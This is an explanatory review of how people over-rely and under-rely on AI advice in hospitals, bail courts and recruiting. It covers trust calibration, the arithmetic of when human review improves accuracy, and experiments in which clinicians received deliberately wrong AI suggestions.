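# Over-reliance and under-reliance on AI advice, and what human review can prevent

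## The two ways to misuse AI advice, and what a human in the loop does

AI advice is a score, label, diagnosis or recommendation that an automated system gives to a person, who then makes the decision. Doctors get it as alerts and marked-up scans, judges as risk scores, and recruiters as lists of suggested candidates. Some of it comes from machine learning and some from points tables simple enough to add up by hand. The advice is sometimes wrong, and the person has to work out when. Over-reliance means accepting the advice when it is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting or ignoring it when it is right. Hospitals, courts and lawmakers mostly respond to both problems by requiring a "human in the loop", a person who must approve or make each decision. This helps only if that person can tell good advice from bad.

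In a hypothetical emergency department, software estimates each patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. An elderly man arrives confused, with low blood pressure and no fever. The software rates him low risk, so the doctor moves him down the queue, but he has sepsis. The following night, the software flags a young woman as high risk. The same doctor has already checked eleven flags on that shift, all false alarms, and dismisses this one without checking, but she does have sepsis.

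In an invented bail court, a judge decides who goes home before trial and who waits in jail. One defendant has a low risk score. The police report describes threats against his former partner, which the score does not take into account, but the judge has four minutes for the hearing and follows the score. He attacks her within the week. Some months later, another defendant has an equally low score, and this one is accurate. She would attend every hearing and stay out of trouble, but the judge remembers the earlier case and jails her anyway. Unlike the hospital, which will probably learn of both its mistakes, the court will learn only of the first, because a woman in jail cannot show that she would have come back.

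### Use, misuse, disuse and abuse

Much of the vocabulary for these failures predates modern AI. *Humans and Automation* (Parasuraman and Riley, 1997) sorts how people deal with automation into four categories. "Use" is an operator's choice to switch the automation on or off. "Misuse" is relying on it so much that the operator stops monitoring properly or makes bad decisions. "Disuse" is neglecting or underusing it, and the paper names false alarms as a common cause. "Abuse" occurs when designers automate a function and managers install it without due regard for its effects on the people who must work with it, which leaves the operator with whatever tasks the machine doesn't do.

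Their point about false alarms depends on a calculation that designers often skip. Suppose 10 of every 2,000 patients have sepsis, and an alarm catches 9 of them but also goes off for one in ten patients without it. That makes 9 true alarms and 199 false ones. A doctor who responds to every alarm will find no sepsis about 22 times in 23, even though the alarm catches 90% of cases. Whoever chose that setting without working out the ratio is partly responsible for the twelfth flag, and Parasuraman and Riley say that abuse can promote both misuse and disuse.

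Parasuraman and Riley call over-reliance "misuse" and under-reliance "disuse." This section covers both errors, so from here on "misuse" means relying on AI advice so much or so little that decisions are worse than they could be.

### Trust and reliance

The doctor may have trusted the software too much on the first night and too little on the second, but observers saw only what the doctor did. In *Trust in automation* (2004), Lee and See distinguish trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is a behaviour. They define trust in a system as the expectation that it will help you reach your goal when you are uncertain and exposed to harm. Following the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein, they say that beliefs about the system shape this attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to action only if circumstances allow.

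Circumstances often keep people from acting on their trust or distrust of an AI tool. A nurse may trust a tool but not use it because opening it takes longer than the decision can wait. A junior doctor may distrust a tool but follow its advice because overriding it means writing a justification that a consultant will read. So a survey in which staff report high trust does not establish how often they follow the advice, let alone whether they follow it when they should.

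Lee and See also distinguish calibration from resolution. Calibration is how well a person's trust matches what the system can do. Overtrust is more trust than the system's capability warrants, and distrust is less. Resolution is how finely trust tracks differences in the system's capability. Resolution probably matters more for a reviewer, because a doctor who gives every sepsis rating the same moderate trust could be well calibrated on average and still not know which ratings to doubt.

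### Automation bias and algorithm aversion

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated output instead of looking for evidence oneself. In *Automation*, a report to NASA's Ames Research Center, Skitka divides the resulting mistakes into two kinds. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the aid failed to flag it, as the doctor did with the elderly man. In a commission error, a person follows the aid's directive without checking it or despite contradictory information. The judge who released the first defendant while the police report was on the desk comes close to a commission error.

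Skitka measured both in eighty undergraduates, who flew simulated flights, using a joystick to keep a moving target centred while they watched a set of gauges and a map. Half of them also had a monitoring aid that announced events and recommended responses. Skitka told this group that the aid could be wrong but the other instruments never were. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six that required a response. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of these six, while students who relied on the instruments alone missed 0.18. On another six events, the aid gave a recommendation that the instruments contradicted, and students followed it 3.92 times on average. Nearly a quarter of them followed it all six times.

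Too much trust is a poor explanation for this, because the students underestimated the aid. They put its reliability at about 82%, when it was 94%, and relied on it anyway. Students with the aid still handled more of the 100 events correctly than those without it, about 89 compared with 84, so the results don't support taking it away.

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) named the opposite tendency algorithm aversion, which means choosing a human forecaster over a statistical model that forecasts better. *Algorithm Aversion* gives the example of a driver who leaves the usual route to work on a hunch and arrives twenty minutes late. The driver will dismiss the mistake, but if a GPS had made the same one, many people would hesitate to use it again. In five studies, participants who had seen a model make forecasts, and therefore errors, were less willing to stake their earnings on it, even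 when they had seen it outperform the human. An earlier meta-analysis of 136 studies on predicting health and behaviour, cited in the paper, found that algorithms outperformed human forecasters by 10% on average.

Neither term fits every bad decision. The doctor who dismissed the twelfth flag had reason to doubt it after the first eleven, and might have treated a colleague with the same record the same way. Dismissing it was under-reliance, because the flag was right, but calling it aversion requires evidence that the doctor held the software to a harsher standard than a person.

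### What the reviewer does

"Human in the loop" covers some very different jobs. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, offer a test for telling them apart: remove the person and see whether a decision still comes out. If nothing comes out, the person is a "gate", and is in the loop. If the system carries on by default and the person can only stop or change what it does, the person is a "switch", and is on the loop. Two products can look almost identical and fall on opposite sides of this line. One acts once somebody approves; the other acts unless somebody vetoes within a set time. An absent reviewer halts the first and makes no difference to the second. (An inattentive one is not much use in either.)

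A person can also review daily logs or weekly audits, rather than individual decisions, and change how the system behaves in the future. Baum and Laux class this as another way of being "on the loop"; others call it "over the loop".

They also distinguish between a person who forms a judgment independently of the system and one who forms it through the system. Their example of independence is breast screening, where software flags likely abnormalities and a radiologist reviews the image and the patient's history. But the radiologist's independence depends on the order of events, because a radiologist who sees the flags before the image already has a hint about where to look. Under judgment-first review, the reviewer records a conclusion before seeing the AI advice.

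Here is how four forms of review might look in the invented hospital and court.

| Form of review | Sepsis software | Bail court | What it asks of the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approving each decision | A doctor confirms or changes every rating before it affects the queue | A judge signs every order to release or detain | Time and evidence to judge each case, and the standing to disagree |
| Monitoring and stepping in | Ratings set the queue automatically; a senior nurse watches and reorders it | Low scorers go home unless a duty judge objects within two hours | Attention through long stretches when nothing is wrong, then speed |
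| Reviewing overall performance | A safety officer compares each month's ratings with the final diagnoses | Administrators compare scores with missed hearings and new arrests | Outcome records, some statistics, and power to change or withdraw the tool |
| Reading independently and comparing | A doctor writes down a rating before the software's rating appears | A judge notes a provisional decision before opening the score | The full unaided work on every case, and a rule for settling disagreements |

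Each form of review has a drawback. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), having a person approve every decision is the strongest control but also the slowest, and it decays into rubber-stamping as the volume rises, while a review of aggregate performance copes with volume but detects harm to individuals late. One response is to combine them. In a radiology example from *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a radiologist overrides a faulty output, a clinical safety officer looks for patterns across cases, and a governance committee can restrict the tool to certain groups of patients. These layers catch different errors, since a radiologist can't tell from one scan that the software does worse on a particular group, and a committee meets too late to help the patient being scanned.

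Reviewers may also have formal power that they rarely use in practice. In 2017 the police in Durham, England, introduced a tool that sorted suspects into low, moderate or high risk of reoffending. Officers kept the final decision, but *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), reports that they frequently followed the tool. The EDPS, which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, treats the case as decision support that was becoming automation in practice. The worry is reasonable, but frequent agreement doesn't prove it, because officers who checked every case carefully would also often agree with a good tool. Distinguishing careful review from automatic agreement would require knowing what officers did when the tool was wrong.

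### Risk scores and clinical decision support

A pretrial risk score is calculated from a defendant's age, current charge and record. One American instrument, the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), came from the Arnold Foundation's analysis of 750,000 cases, according to Utah Courts' *Utah Public Safety Assessment Frequently Asked Questions*. Researchers kept the nine factors that best predicted whether a released defendant would miss court or face a new arrest. They are the defendant's age, whether the current charge is violent, whether another charge is pending, and six items about earlier convictions, incarceration and missed court dates. The factors do not include race, ethnicity or geography, according to the Laura and John Arnold Foundation's *Public Safety Assessment* (2016).

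These factors produce two scores from 1 to 6, one for missing court and one for a new arrest, and a yes-or-no flag for a new violent arrest. The points table in Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *Public Safety Assessment* (2020) shows how simple the calculation is. For missing court, any prior conviction adds 1 point, one missed date in the past two years adds 2 (two or more add 4), and an older missed date adds 1. A defendant with a prior conviction, one recent missed date and one older one has 4 points, which converts to a score of 4. With a second recent missed date, the defendant would have 6 points and a score of 5.

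A risk score gives the judge a rate for a group of people. In a leaflet from Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research, people with the lowest score for missing court have a success rate of 89%, so about 11 in 100 of them will still miss a hearing. When one of them does, that does not show that the score was wrong. It is therefore hard to show from a single case that a judge relied too much on a risk score, unless the judge had important information that the score leaves out, like the threats in the police report.

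Judges also receive suggested release conditions that reflect local policy. Each jurisdiction draws up a matrix that converts scores into these suggestions, as Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *How the PSA Works* explains. In the leaflet's example, the matrix suggests release with pretrial services for a person with a 5 for missing court and a 6 for new arrest. A judge who departs from that suggestion may fully accept the scores but disagree with the jurisdiction's policy on how to respond to them.

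Clinical decision support is a broad category of software that gives clinicians alerts, scores, image readings or suggested diagnoses about a patient. JD Supra's *(Don't Fear) the Regulator*, a legal summary of recent American guidance, lists recommended orders, checks of a patient's details against treatment guidelines, safety alerts and reminders about preventive care. A typical alert computes a risk from measurements already in the patient's record and interrupts the clinician when the risk passes a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more sick patients but raises more false alarms. Image-reading software marks a suspicious area on a scan or attaches a probability of disease. A 2016 law excludes some decision support from the definition of a medical device. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) interprets that law in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), and does not extend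 the exclusion to software it considers to be analysing medical images.

### What each kind of evidence can show

To count over-reliance and under-reliance, a researcher has to know when the advice was right. In an experiment, the researcher can decide that in advance. Skitka programmed the events and chose which ones the aid would get wrong, and so could count every error. But the job was simplified, with students using a joystick in a cubicle and no lives at stake. In any experiment of this kind, the researcher also sets how often the advice is wrong, and may make it wrong far more often than it is at work.

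Field studies observe real work but usually lack a record of which decisions were right. Kaya and Bogers (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, analysed 58,765 vacancies handled at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, where recruiters could look at a list of AI-suggested candidates or skip it. The logs record whom the recruiters viewed, clicked on and contacted. But recruiters chose when to look at the list, often according to how difficult a vacancy seemed, so the vacancies with and without AI advice already differed. Jobindex also doesn't know who was hired, and nobody can tell which of the skipped suggestions were good. Assigning the advice at random would solve the problem of recruiters choosing when to use it, but the outcomes would still be missing. In bail courts, outcomes are missing systematically, because researchers can observe new arrests only among the defendants whom judges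 released. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem.

Usage records, such as the share of alerts that doctors override, are plentiful but easy to misread. Doctors may override nine alerts in ten because they are careless or because the alerts are bad.

Case histories give the sequence of events that the numbers leave out. Lee and See mention the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose automated navigation failed and whose crew let the ship drift off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Investigators can establish what the crew looked at and took for granted, but not how often crews miss such a failure, because nobody investigates the voyages on which an officer checked a second instrument and corrected the course.

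## Theory: how people weigh advice and when their review helps

Over-reliance tends to grow out of ordinary pressures. A ship's officer whose navigation system has worked on every earlier voyage has little reason to check a second instrument, and usually has other work waiting. Under-reliance has other causes, such as having watched the system fail. Whether a human reviewer improves decisions overall depends on how often the reviewer corrects wrong advice, how often they override correct advice, and how good the advice was to begin with.

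### Why people accept wrong advice

Researchers had mostly studied automation bias separately from complacency, which means not watching an automated system closely enough. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the experiments on both and used attention to explain them together. Complacency appears when manual tasks compete with the automated one for a person's attention. A nurse with six patients and a monitor that is nearly always right will look at the patients instead of checking the monitor. This is a sensible way to divide the time for most of the shift, but the occasional patient whom the monitor gets wrong suffers for it.

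A trusting temperament may have little to do with over-reliance. Lee and See describe a 1993 experiment by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman in which people who scored high on a complacency questionnaire caught 53.4% of automation failures when the system's reliability stayed constant, while low scorers caught 18.7%. Lee and See suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to what a system can do. That explanation is a guess about one surprising result, but the result is evidence against choosing reviewers because they are suspicious by nature.

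Anchoring is another cause. People who see a number before they judge tend to start from it and adjust too little, so a judge who sees a risk score of 5 looks for reasons to move away from 5. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) warn in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* that people who commit to an answer before seeing the advice may anchor on that answer instead. They reanalysed an image-classification experiment by Tejeda and colleagues, in which people who answered first followed the AI less often and were less accurate than people who saw its advice straight away. Judgment-first review therefore replaces the AI's advice with the reviewer's first guess as the anchor, which helps only if that guess is the better starting point.

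Checking advice also takes effort, and people weigh that effort against the benefit of thinking harder, according to *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments. They over-rely less when a mistake might mean sending their boss an unprofessional email than when they are judging the mood of a tweet. The review also reports that people rely more on AI advice when they lack expertise, especially as tasks get more complex. Deferring to the AI may be reasonable for novices, who would often do worse alone, but it means they can contribute little as reviewers.

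Shared responsibility could also weaken checking. Suppose a doctor and a piece of software each miss 10% of tumours, and their misses are unrelated. If a patient is treated whenever either of them finds the tumour, only 1% of tumours are missed. If the doctor looks less carefully because the software is there, and so misses 40%, the combined miss rate rises to 4%. If the doctor looks only where the software has put a mark, it rises to 10%, the same as with the software alone.

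These causes look alike to an observer. A doctor who confirms a wrong rating in twenty seconds may be overloaded, may be anchored, or may assume that the software knows better. But the remedies differ. Hiding the rating until the doctor has examined the patient might reduce anchoring, but it would not help a doctor with too many patients.

### Why people reject right advice

Dietvorst and colleagues found that participants avoided a model after seeing it make mistakes. People can also reject advice from a system they have never seen fail. Raees and Papangelis attribute this to people's confidence that they can decide without help and to a prior belief that an algorithm's advice is inferior. Earlier work cited in *Do Students Rely on AI?* (2025) found that people who were highly confident in their first decision relied on themselves more, particularly when that decision was right. Their confidence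 evidently carried some information about the case, which would be lost under a rule that discouraged all confident overrides.

People may also reject advice because they want to stay in control. Lee and See mention operators in paper mills who rejected automated controllers and so lost some of the benefits. The operators may have wanted to keep control of the work, but they may instead have doubted the controllers or worried about their jobs. The wish for control is easier to understand in a judge or a doctor, who has to answer for the decision and may prefer making their own mistake to copying one from a machine.

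People can also overvalue what only they know. A judge sees how a defendant behaves in the courtroom, which the risk score doesn't include. But a defendant's nervousness may not predict whether he will return to court, and if it doesn't, a judge who gives it weight adds noise to the score. The judge also knows all the reasons for their own view but sees only the tool's score, so their own view can easily seem better supported than it is.

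### Calibrated trust, and where it falls short

Lee and See argue that trust should be specific as well as calibrated. Functional specificity means trusting each function of a system according to how well it works, and temporal specificity means adjusting that trust as conditions change. A doctor might trust a sepsis tool for most adults but not for patients with no recorded temperature, and trust it less in the week after a software update.

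They also say such trust can rest on the system's performance so far, the process it uses, and the purpose its designers built it for. Trust based only on a track record is fragile. A track record also doesn't show how the system will handle a new kind of case, but a doctor who knows that the designers used only adult records can doubt the tool's rating of a child before it has got one wrong.

A reviewer whose trust is perfectly calibrated to a tool's reliability can still make worse decisions than one who follows every recommendation. Schoeffer and colleagues work out the result for a tool that is right in 70% of yes/no decisions and a reviewer who knows this and therefore follows it 70% of the time. If the reviewer can't tell good advice from bad, the choice of which advice to follow is random. Out of 100 decisions, the reviewer will on average follow 49 pieces of right advice and override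 9 pieces of wrong advice, for 58 right decisions. Following every recommendation would give 70 right decisions on average.

Whether a reviewer can do better depends partly on the kind of mistake the tool makes. In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) distinguish systematic errors, which follow a pattern a person could spot, from random ones, which don't. If all of a tool's errors are random, people should always follow it if it is more accurate than they are on average, and never if it is less accurate. Judging each piece of advice separately makes sense only when there are systematic errors to find, as when a sepsis tool regularly underrates the risk to patients without a fever.

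### The arithmetic of review

For a yes/no decision, three numbers determine how accurate the decisions are after review. Call the accuracy of the advice *a*. Call the share of wrong advice that the reviewer corrects *c*, and the share of right advice that the reviewer wrongly overrides *w*. The final decision is right when the advice was right and the reviewer left it alone, or when the advice was wrong and the reviewer changed it:

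final accuracy = a(1 − w) + (1 − a)c

Review beats the AI alone when this is greater than *a*. Subtracting *a* from both sides leaves (1 − a)c − aw > 0, which means that the reviewer must correct more decisions than they spoil. Dividing through gives the condition on the reviewer's skill:

c/w > a/(1 − a)

Suppose a reviewer handles 1,000 cases, correcting half of the wrong advice (c = 50%) and overriding 5% of the right advice (w = 5%). If the advice is 90% accurate, the reviewer wrongly overrides 45 of the 900 right recommendations and corrects 50 of the 100 wrong ones. That leaves 905 right decisions, so accuracy rises to 90.5%. If the advice is 98% accurate, the same reviewer wrongly overrides 49 of the 980 right recommendations and corrects 10 of the 20 wrong ones, so accuracy falls to 94.1%.

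| Accuracy of the advice | Right advice spoiled, per 1,000 cases | Wrong advice corrected | Right decisions after review | c/w must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 40 | 100 | 860 | 4 |
| 90% | 45 | 50 | 905 | 9 |
| 96% | 48 | 20 | 932 | 24 |
| 98% | 49 | 10 | 941 | 49 |

The reviewer in the table has a c/w of 10 throughout, and breaks even when the advice is about 91% accurate. To break even at 98%, a reviewer who still caught half of the errors could spoil only about 1% of the right advice. Better advice leaves fewer errors to correct and more right answers to spoil, so review becomes harder to justify on accuracy alone. Each override is also less likely to be right. The reviewer in the table is right in 50 of 95 overrides when the advice is 90% accurate, but in only 10 of 59 when it is 98% accurate.

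The table assumes that *c* and *w* stay fixed as the advice improves, which they probably don't. Schoeffer and colleagues cite an experiment by Dunning and colleagues in which people over-relied on a highly capable system and under-relied on a weaker one. A reviewer who sees fewer errors may stop looking for them, which lowers *c*, but may also override less, which lowers *w*. The errors that remain in a better system may also be harder to spot. An organisation that upgrades its software would need to measure both rates again.

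The same test applies to published results. In one experiment by Liu and colleagues, the AI was right 67.4% of the time. Schoeffer and colleagues calculate that participants who saw fixed explanations made correct overrides in 4.1% of all decisions and wrong overrides in 10.0%. They therefore corrected about 13% of the wrong advice and overrode about 15% of the right advice. Because their overrides were no better than chance, following the AI less would not have helped them, even though they followed it in 86% of cases, which looks like over-reliance.

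Another experiment, by Schoeffer's own group, used weaker advice, which was right only 57.1% of the time. Participants made the wrong decision in a third of the cases where the advice was right, which would greatly reduce accuracy with a good tool. But they also corrected half of the wrong advice, so the final accuracy rose slightly, to 59.5%. With advice that poor, review improves accuracy as long as *c* is more than about 1.3 times *w*.

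When a study reports only overall accuracy, the formula can still give a range for how often people overrode correct advice. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025), people tried to detect lies with the help of a model that was 90% accurate, and they were right 76% of the time. They must have overridden between about 16% of the model's correct judgments, if they corrected none of its errors, and about 27%, if they corrected all of them.

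Results from small samples should be read cautiously, because a reviewer with no skill will sometimes beat the AI by luck. Schoeffer and colleagues consider a reviewer who makes ten decisions with advice that is 70% accurate, and who follows seven of the recommendations, picked at random. They calculate that this reviewer will outscore the AI about 18% of the time.

### When one error costs more than the other

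Errors in a hospital or a court are rarely equally serious, though the calculations so far have treated them that way. Suppose that in the 98% example the reviewer's 10 corrections all catch sepsis patients whom the software had rated low risk, and the 49 spoiled decisions all send healthy people for an unnecessary blood test. Accuracy has fallen by almost four points, but the review is still worth having if missing one case of sepsis is worse than about five unnecessary tests. Most doctors would say it is much worse.

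In general, let B be the average benefit of a correction and H the average harm of a wrong override. Review then does more good than harm when

c/w > [a/(1 − a)] × (H/B)

Review can also be less worthwhile when one kind of error is more serious than the other. A doctor who mostly dismisses flags will spare some patients a test, which is a small benefit (B), and leave some sick patients untreated, which is a large harm (H). The same override rates would then do more damage than the fall in accuracy suggests.

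Schoeffer and colleagues suggest using F-beta scores, which can weight the two kinds of misplaced reliance differently. One version penalizes following wrong advice more than overriding right advice. But a hospital cares about missed sepsis, and a doctor can miss it either by following a wrong low rating or by overriding a right high one. Weighting over-reliance more heavily therefore doesn't replace deciding how bad a missed case is compared with a needless test.

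### What the reviewer knows that the AI does not

A reviewer who uses advice well combines it with their own opinion, and Bayes' rule describes how. Suppose a doctor is 70% sure that each of 100 patients has a disease. If the doctor's confidence is accurate, 70 of them have it and 30 don't, so the odds are 7:3. A tool flags 90% of patients with the disease and 10% of those without it, so a flag is nine times as likely for a sick patient as for a healthy one. Statisticians call this number the likelihood ratio. The tool will flag 63 of the 70 sick patients and 3 of the 30 healthy ones, so the odds among flagged patients are 63:3, and the doctor should now be about 95% sure that a flagged patient has the disease. Multiplying 7:3 by 9 gives the same odds directly.

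The tool leaves 7 sick patients and 27 healthy ones unflagged, so when it does not flag a patient, the doctor's confidence in the disease should drop from 70% to about 21%. A doctor who trusts the rule should then give up the original diagnosis. Keeping it would make sense only if the doctor had started out more than 90% sure, since the doctor's own evidence would then outweigh the tool's.

This calculation requires the two opinions to be independent, meaning that the tool is no more likely to err on patients whom the doctor also gets wrong. Often it is more likely to, because both use the same evidence. Suppose a harmless shadow on the scan made the doctor suspect disease in many of the 30 healthy patients, and also leads the tool to flag 15 of them instead of 3. The flagged patients then include 63 who are sick and 15 who are healthy, so the doctor should be about 81% sure that a flagged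 patient is sick. In the extreme case, where the flag reflects nothing beyond what the doctor has already considered, the doctor should stay at 70%. A doctor who treats the flag as new evidence counts the same shadow twice. In experiments, radiologists have often done badly at combining their own judgment with the tool's.

Shared errors also limit what a second person can catch. *Beyond AI advice* (2026), which covers ten datasets, compared giving people an AI's advice with having a person and the AI decide separately and a second person settle any disagreement. The second procedure was more accurate. People who received the advice seldom changed their minds when it was right and they were wrong, whereas the tie-breakers tended to side with the AI when it was right. But the procedure was no better at catching the AI's mistakes, because people judging independently made choices similar to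 the AI's when the AI was wrong. The gain came from keeping more of the AI's correct answers, and the AI was right 77% of the time.

A reviewer improves accuracy only by having information the AI lacks or by making different mistakes, and doesn't have to be more accurate than the AI overall. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) describes a test in which an AI judged whether statements were factual and was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 75.1% for human raters. When people judged only the items on which the AI's confidence was 0.62 or lower, the combined accuracy rose to 89.3%. On those items, people were right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%. These figures imply that people judged about one item in seven. If they had made the final decision on every item, accuracy would have fallen to 75.1%.

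Showing people the AI's answer can waste this advantage. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examined 122 items on which an AI had low confidence, 76 of which it got wrong. On the items the AI got right, participants who saw its two leading answers were 17.4 percentage points more accurate than participants working without help. On the items it got wrong, where the researchers wanted human judgment, they were 5.3 points more accurate, a difference that could easily be chance.

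### Measuring appropriate reliance

A doctor who agrees with a tool might have made the same diagnosis without it. Schemmer and colleagues therefore ask people to decide first, then show them the advice and let them decide again. They leave out the cases in which the first decision and the advice already match, and calculate two measures from the rest:

- *Relative AI reliance* is the share of cases in which the person switches to the right answer, out of all cases in which the person was wrong at first and the advice was right.
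- *Relative self-reliance* is the share of cases in which the person keeps the right answer, out of all cases in which the person was right at first and the advice was wrong.

A perfect reviewer would score 100% on both relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance. A reviewer who always switches to the AI's advice scores 100% on the first and 0% on the second, and one who never switches scores the reverse.

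Schemmer and colleagues tried the measures on 200 people recruited online, who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Each person read 16 reviews, chosen so that the AI was wrong on half, although it was 86% accurate on the full set. Without explanations, relative AI reliance was 29.6% and relative self-reliance was 71.9%. The researchers interpreted the higher figure as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice to a large degree.

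People kept 71.9% of their right answers when the AI's advice was wrong, but this may reflect stubbornness rather than good judgment. They gave up the other 28.1%, and they switched to right advice 29.6% of the time, so they were almost equally willing to switch whether the advice was right or wrong. Another group, which saw explanations highlighting the words behind the AI's verdict, switched to right advice 38.9% of the time and to wrong advice 30.6% of the time, which suggests some ability to tell the difference. Neither group became significantly more accurate than it had been unaided.

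Together with the accuracy of the reviewer's first judgments, these measures determine *c* and *w* in the accuracy formula. Suppose a reviewer is right 80% of the time alone, makes errors unrelated to the AI's, and scores 70% on both measures. When the AI is wrong, this reviewer is right at first in 80% of cases and holds firm in 70% of those, so *c* is 56%. When the AI is right, the reviewer is wrong at first in 20% of cases and fails to switch in 30% of those, so *w* is 6%. This assumes that the reviewer never abandons an answer the AI has confirmed. Such a reviewer barely improves on advice that is 90% accurate and makes 95% accurate advice worse.

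Raees and Papangelis found that ten of their 22 experiments used Schemmer and colleagues' approach to counting reliance, and another ten used an older one that looks only at the advice and the final decision. The two approaches differ when a person starts out wrong, gets wrong advice and stays wrong. The older approach counts this as over-reliance, while Schemmer and colleagues leave it out because the advice did not change the person's mind. The older approach is the right one for counting how many errors get past a reviewer, but Schemmer and colleagues' is better for counting how many the advice caused.

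The two-step method is also hard to apply in many real jobs, where the advice is on the screen from the start. There is no first decision to record, and asking for one changes the job. Twenty of the 22 experiments relied mainly on novices, whose switching rates may not be a good guide to those of doctors or judges.

### Two standards for success

Review can succeed by one standard and fail by another. The stricter standard is that the person improves on what the AI would have decided alone. The more lenient one is that a person does no worse with AI advice than without it. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, use the related terms "human augmentation", for when the combination beats the human alone, and "synergy", for when it beats both the human and the AI.

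One experiment in their review shows how far apart the results can be. People judged fake hotel reviews and pictures of birds, with an AI that was 73% accurate on each task. On the hotel reviews, people scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, so they would have done better to follow all of its advice. On the birds, people scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI, which was better than either could do alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust themselves. It may also matter how much people's errors differ from the AI's. If the errors were unrelated, the person, the AI or both would have been right on 95% of the birds. That is the most people could have scored by choosing between the two answers, and they came close. On the hotel reviews they could have scored up to 88% this way, and they fell far short.

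Across 106 experiments, Vaccaro and colleagues found the same split. Human-AI combinations beat humans alone by 0.64 standard deviations (Hedges' g) but fell short of the better of the human or the AI alone by 0.23. The combination beat both by 0.46 when the human was stronger, but fell short of the AI by 0.54 when the AI was stronger. This is roughly what the formula predicts, since a strong AI gives more correct answers that a reviewer can wrongly overrule. In over 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after getting the AI's input, so the result is directly relevant to human review.

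Results with newer AI are much the same. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, examined 420 papers on generative AI, almost none of which were in the earlier review. Combinations beat humans alone by 0.53 but fell short of the better of the two working alone by 0.35. AI agents searched for the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers made only small checks, so some individual figures may be wrong. Results also varied widely between experiments, so the average is a poor guide to any particular hospital. Only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons included the AI working alone. The rest can show whether AI advice helps people, but not whether adding a person improves on the AI's own performance.

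The right standard depends on what would replace the review. If the law forbids leaving the decision to software, the realistic alternative is a person without advice, so the lenient standard applies. If the software could act alone, the reviewer has to improve accuracy, prevent the more serious errors or provide some benefit that accuracy doesn't capture. Suppose the reviewer who turned 980 right decisions into 941 would have got 850 right without advice. With advice, the reviewer makes 91 fewer errors than without it, but 39 more than the software would make alone.

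## Experiments in which clinicians are given wrong AI advice

Researchers measure how often clinicians accept wrong AI advice by giving them cases with known answers and attaching advice to each case, some of it deliberately wrong.

How harmful wrong advice appears depends on what researchers compare it with. Suppose doctors diagnose 60% of cases correctly on their own, 80% with right advice and 40% with wrong advice. Wrong advice lowers their accuracy by 20 percentage points. An experiment that compares only right advice with wrong advice would show a gap of 40 points, but half of that is the benefit of right advice.

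### Radiologists and an invented AI

In the best-known experiment of this kind, *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they were told came from a new AI system. The researchers had actually chosen the suggestions themselves. Each suggestion was a BI-RADS category, a standard grade for how suspicious a mammogram looks. The first ten were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The first two columns of results below come from *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning.

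| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 62% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 64% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 71% |

The overall figures can be calculated from the other two columns because 28 of the 40 suggestions were right. Accepting every suggestion from the invented system would have produced 70% correct grades. Only the very experienced radiologists matched that, and the other two groups did worse. The 11 members of the inexperienced group had been reading mammograms for five months on average, according to the trade publication Diagnostic Imaging.

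Both columns come from readings with a suggestion on the screen, so the gap between them reflects both how much wrong suggestions hurt accuracy and how much right ones improved it. The results still show that a wrong grade from a system with a short record of success could mislead even specialists most of the time.

A tool can also mislead by failing to mark a cancer, which leads to the omission errors that Skitka measured in flight simulations. In an eye-tracking experiment that Sánchez reviews, ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service read 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. On the cancers that the AI missed, their median sensitivity (the share of cancers a reader catches) fell from 71% without the AI to 39% with it. Because the same people also read the cases unaided, this 32-point fall is a fairer estimate of the effect of the tool's misses. Readers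 also looked at these cases less often and for less time, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. This suggests that they overlooked some cancers because they had not searched properly, but the size of the effect is uncertain because the experiment had only ten readers and a test set with many AI errors.

### Physicians trained to question ChatGPT

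A radiologist can check a mark on a scan by looking at the marked spot, but checking the written argument that comes with a chatbot's diagnosis can take nearly as much work as making the diagnosis. One remedy is to teach physicians how language models make mistakes.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) reports a randomized trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan, all of whom had completed a 20-hour course on AI. The course covered what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, using the usual reference sources and, if they chose, recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half of the physicians were given unaltered recommendations, and the other half were given recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the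 six cases. Because the researchers planted the errors, it matters little that far stronger models have appeared since.

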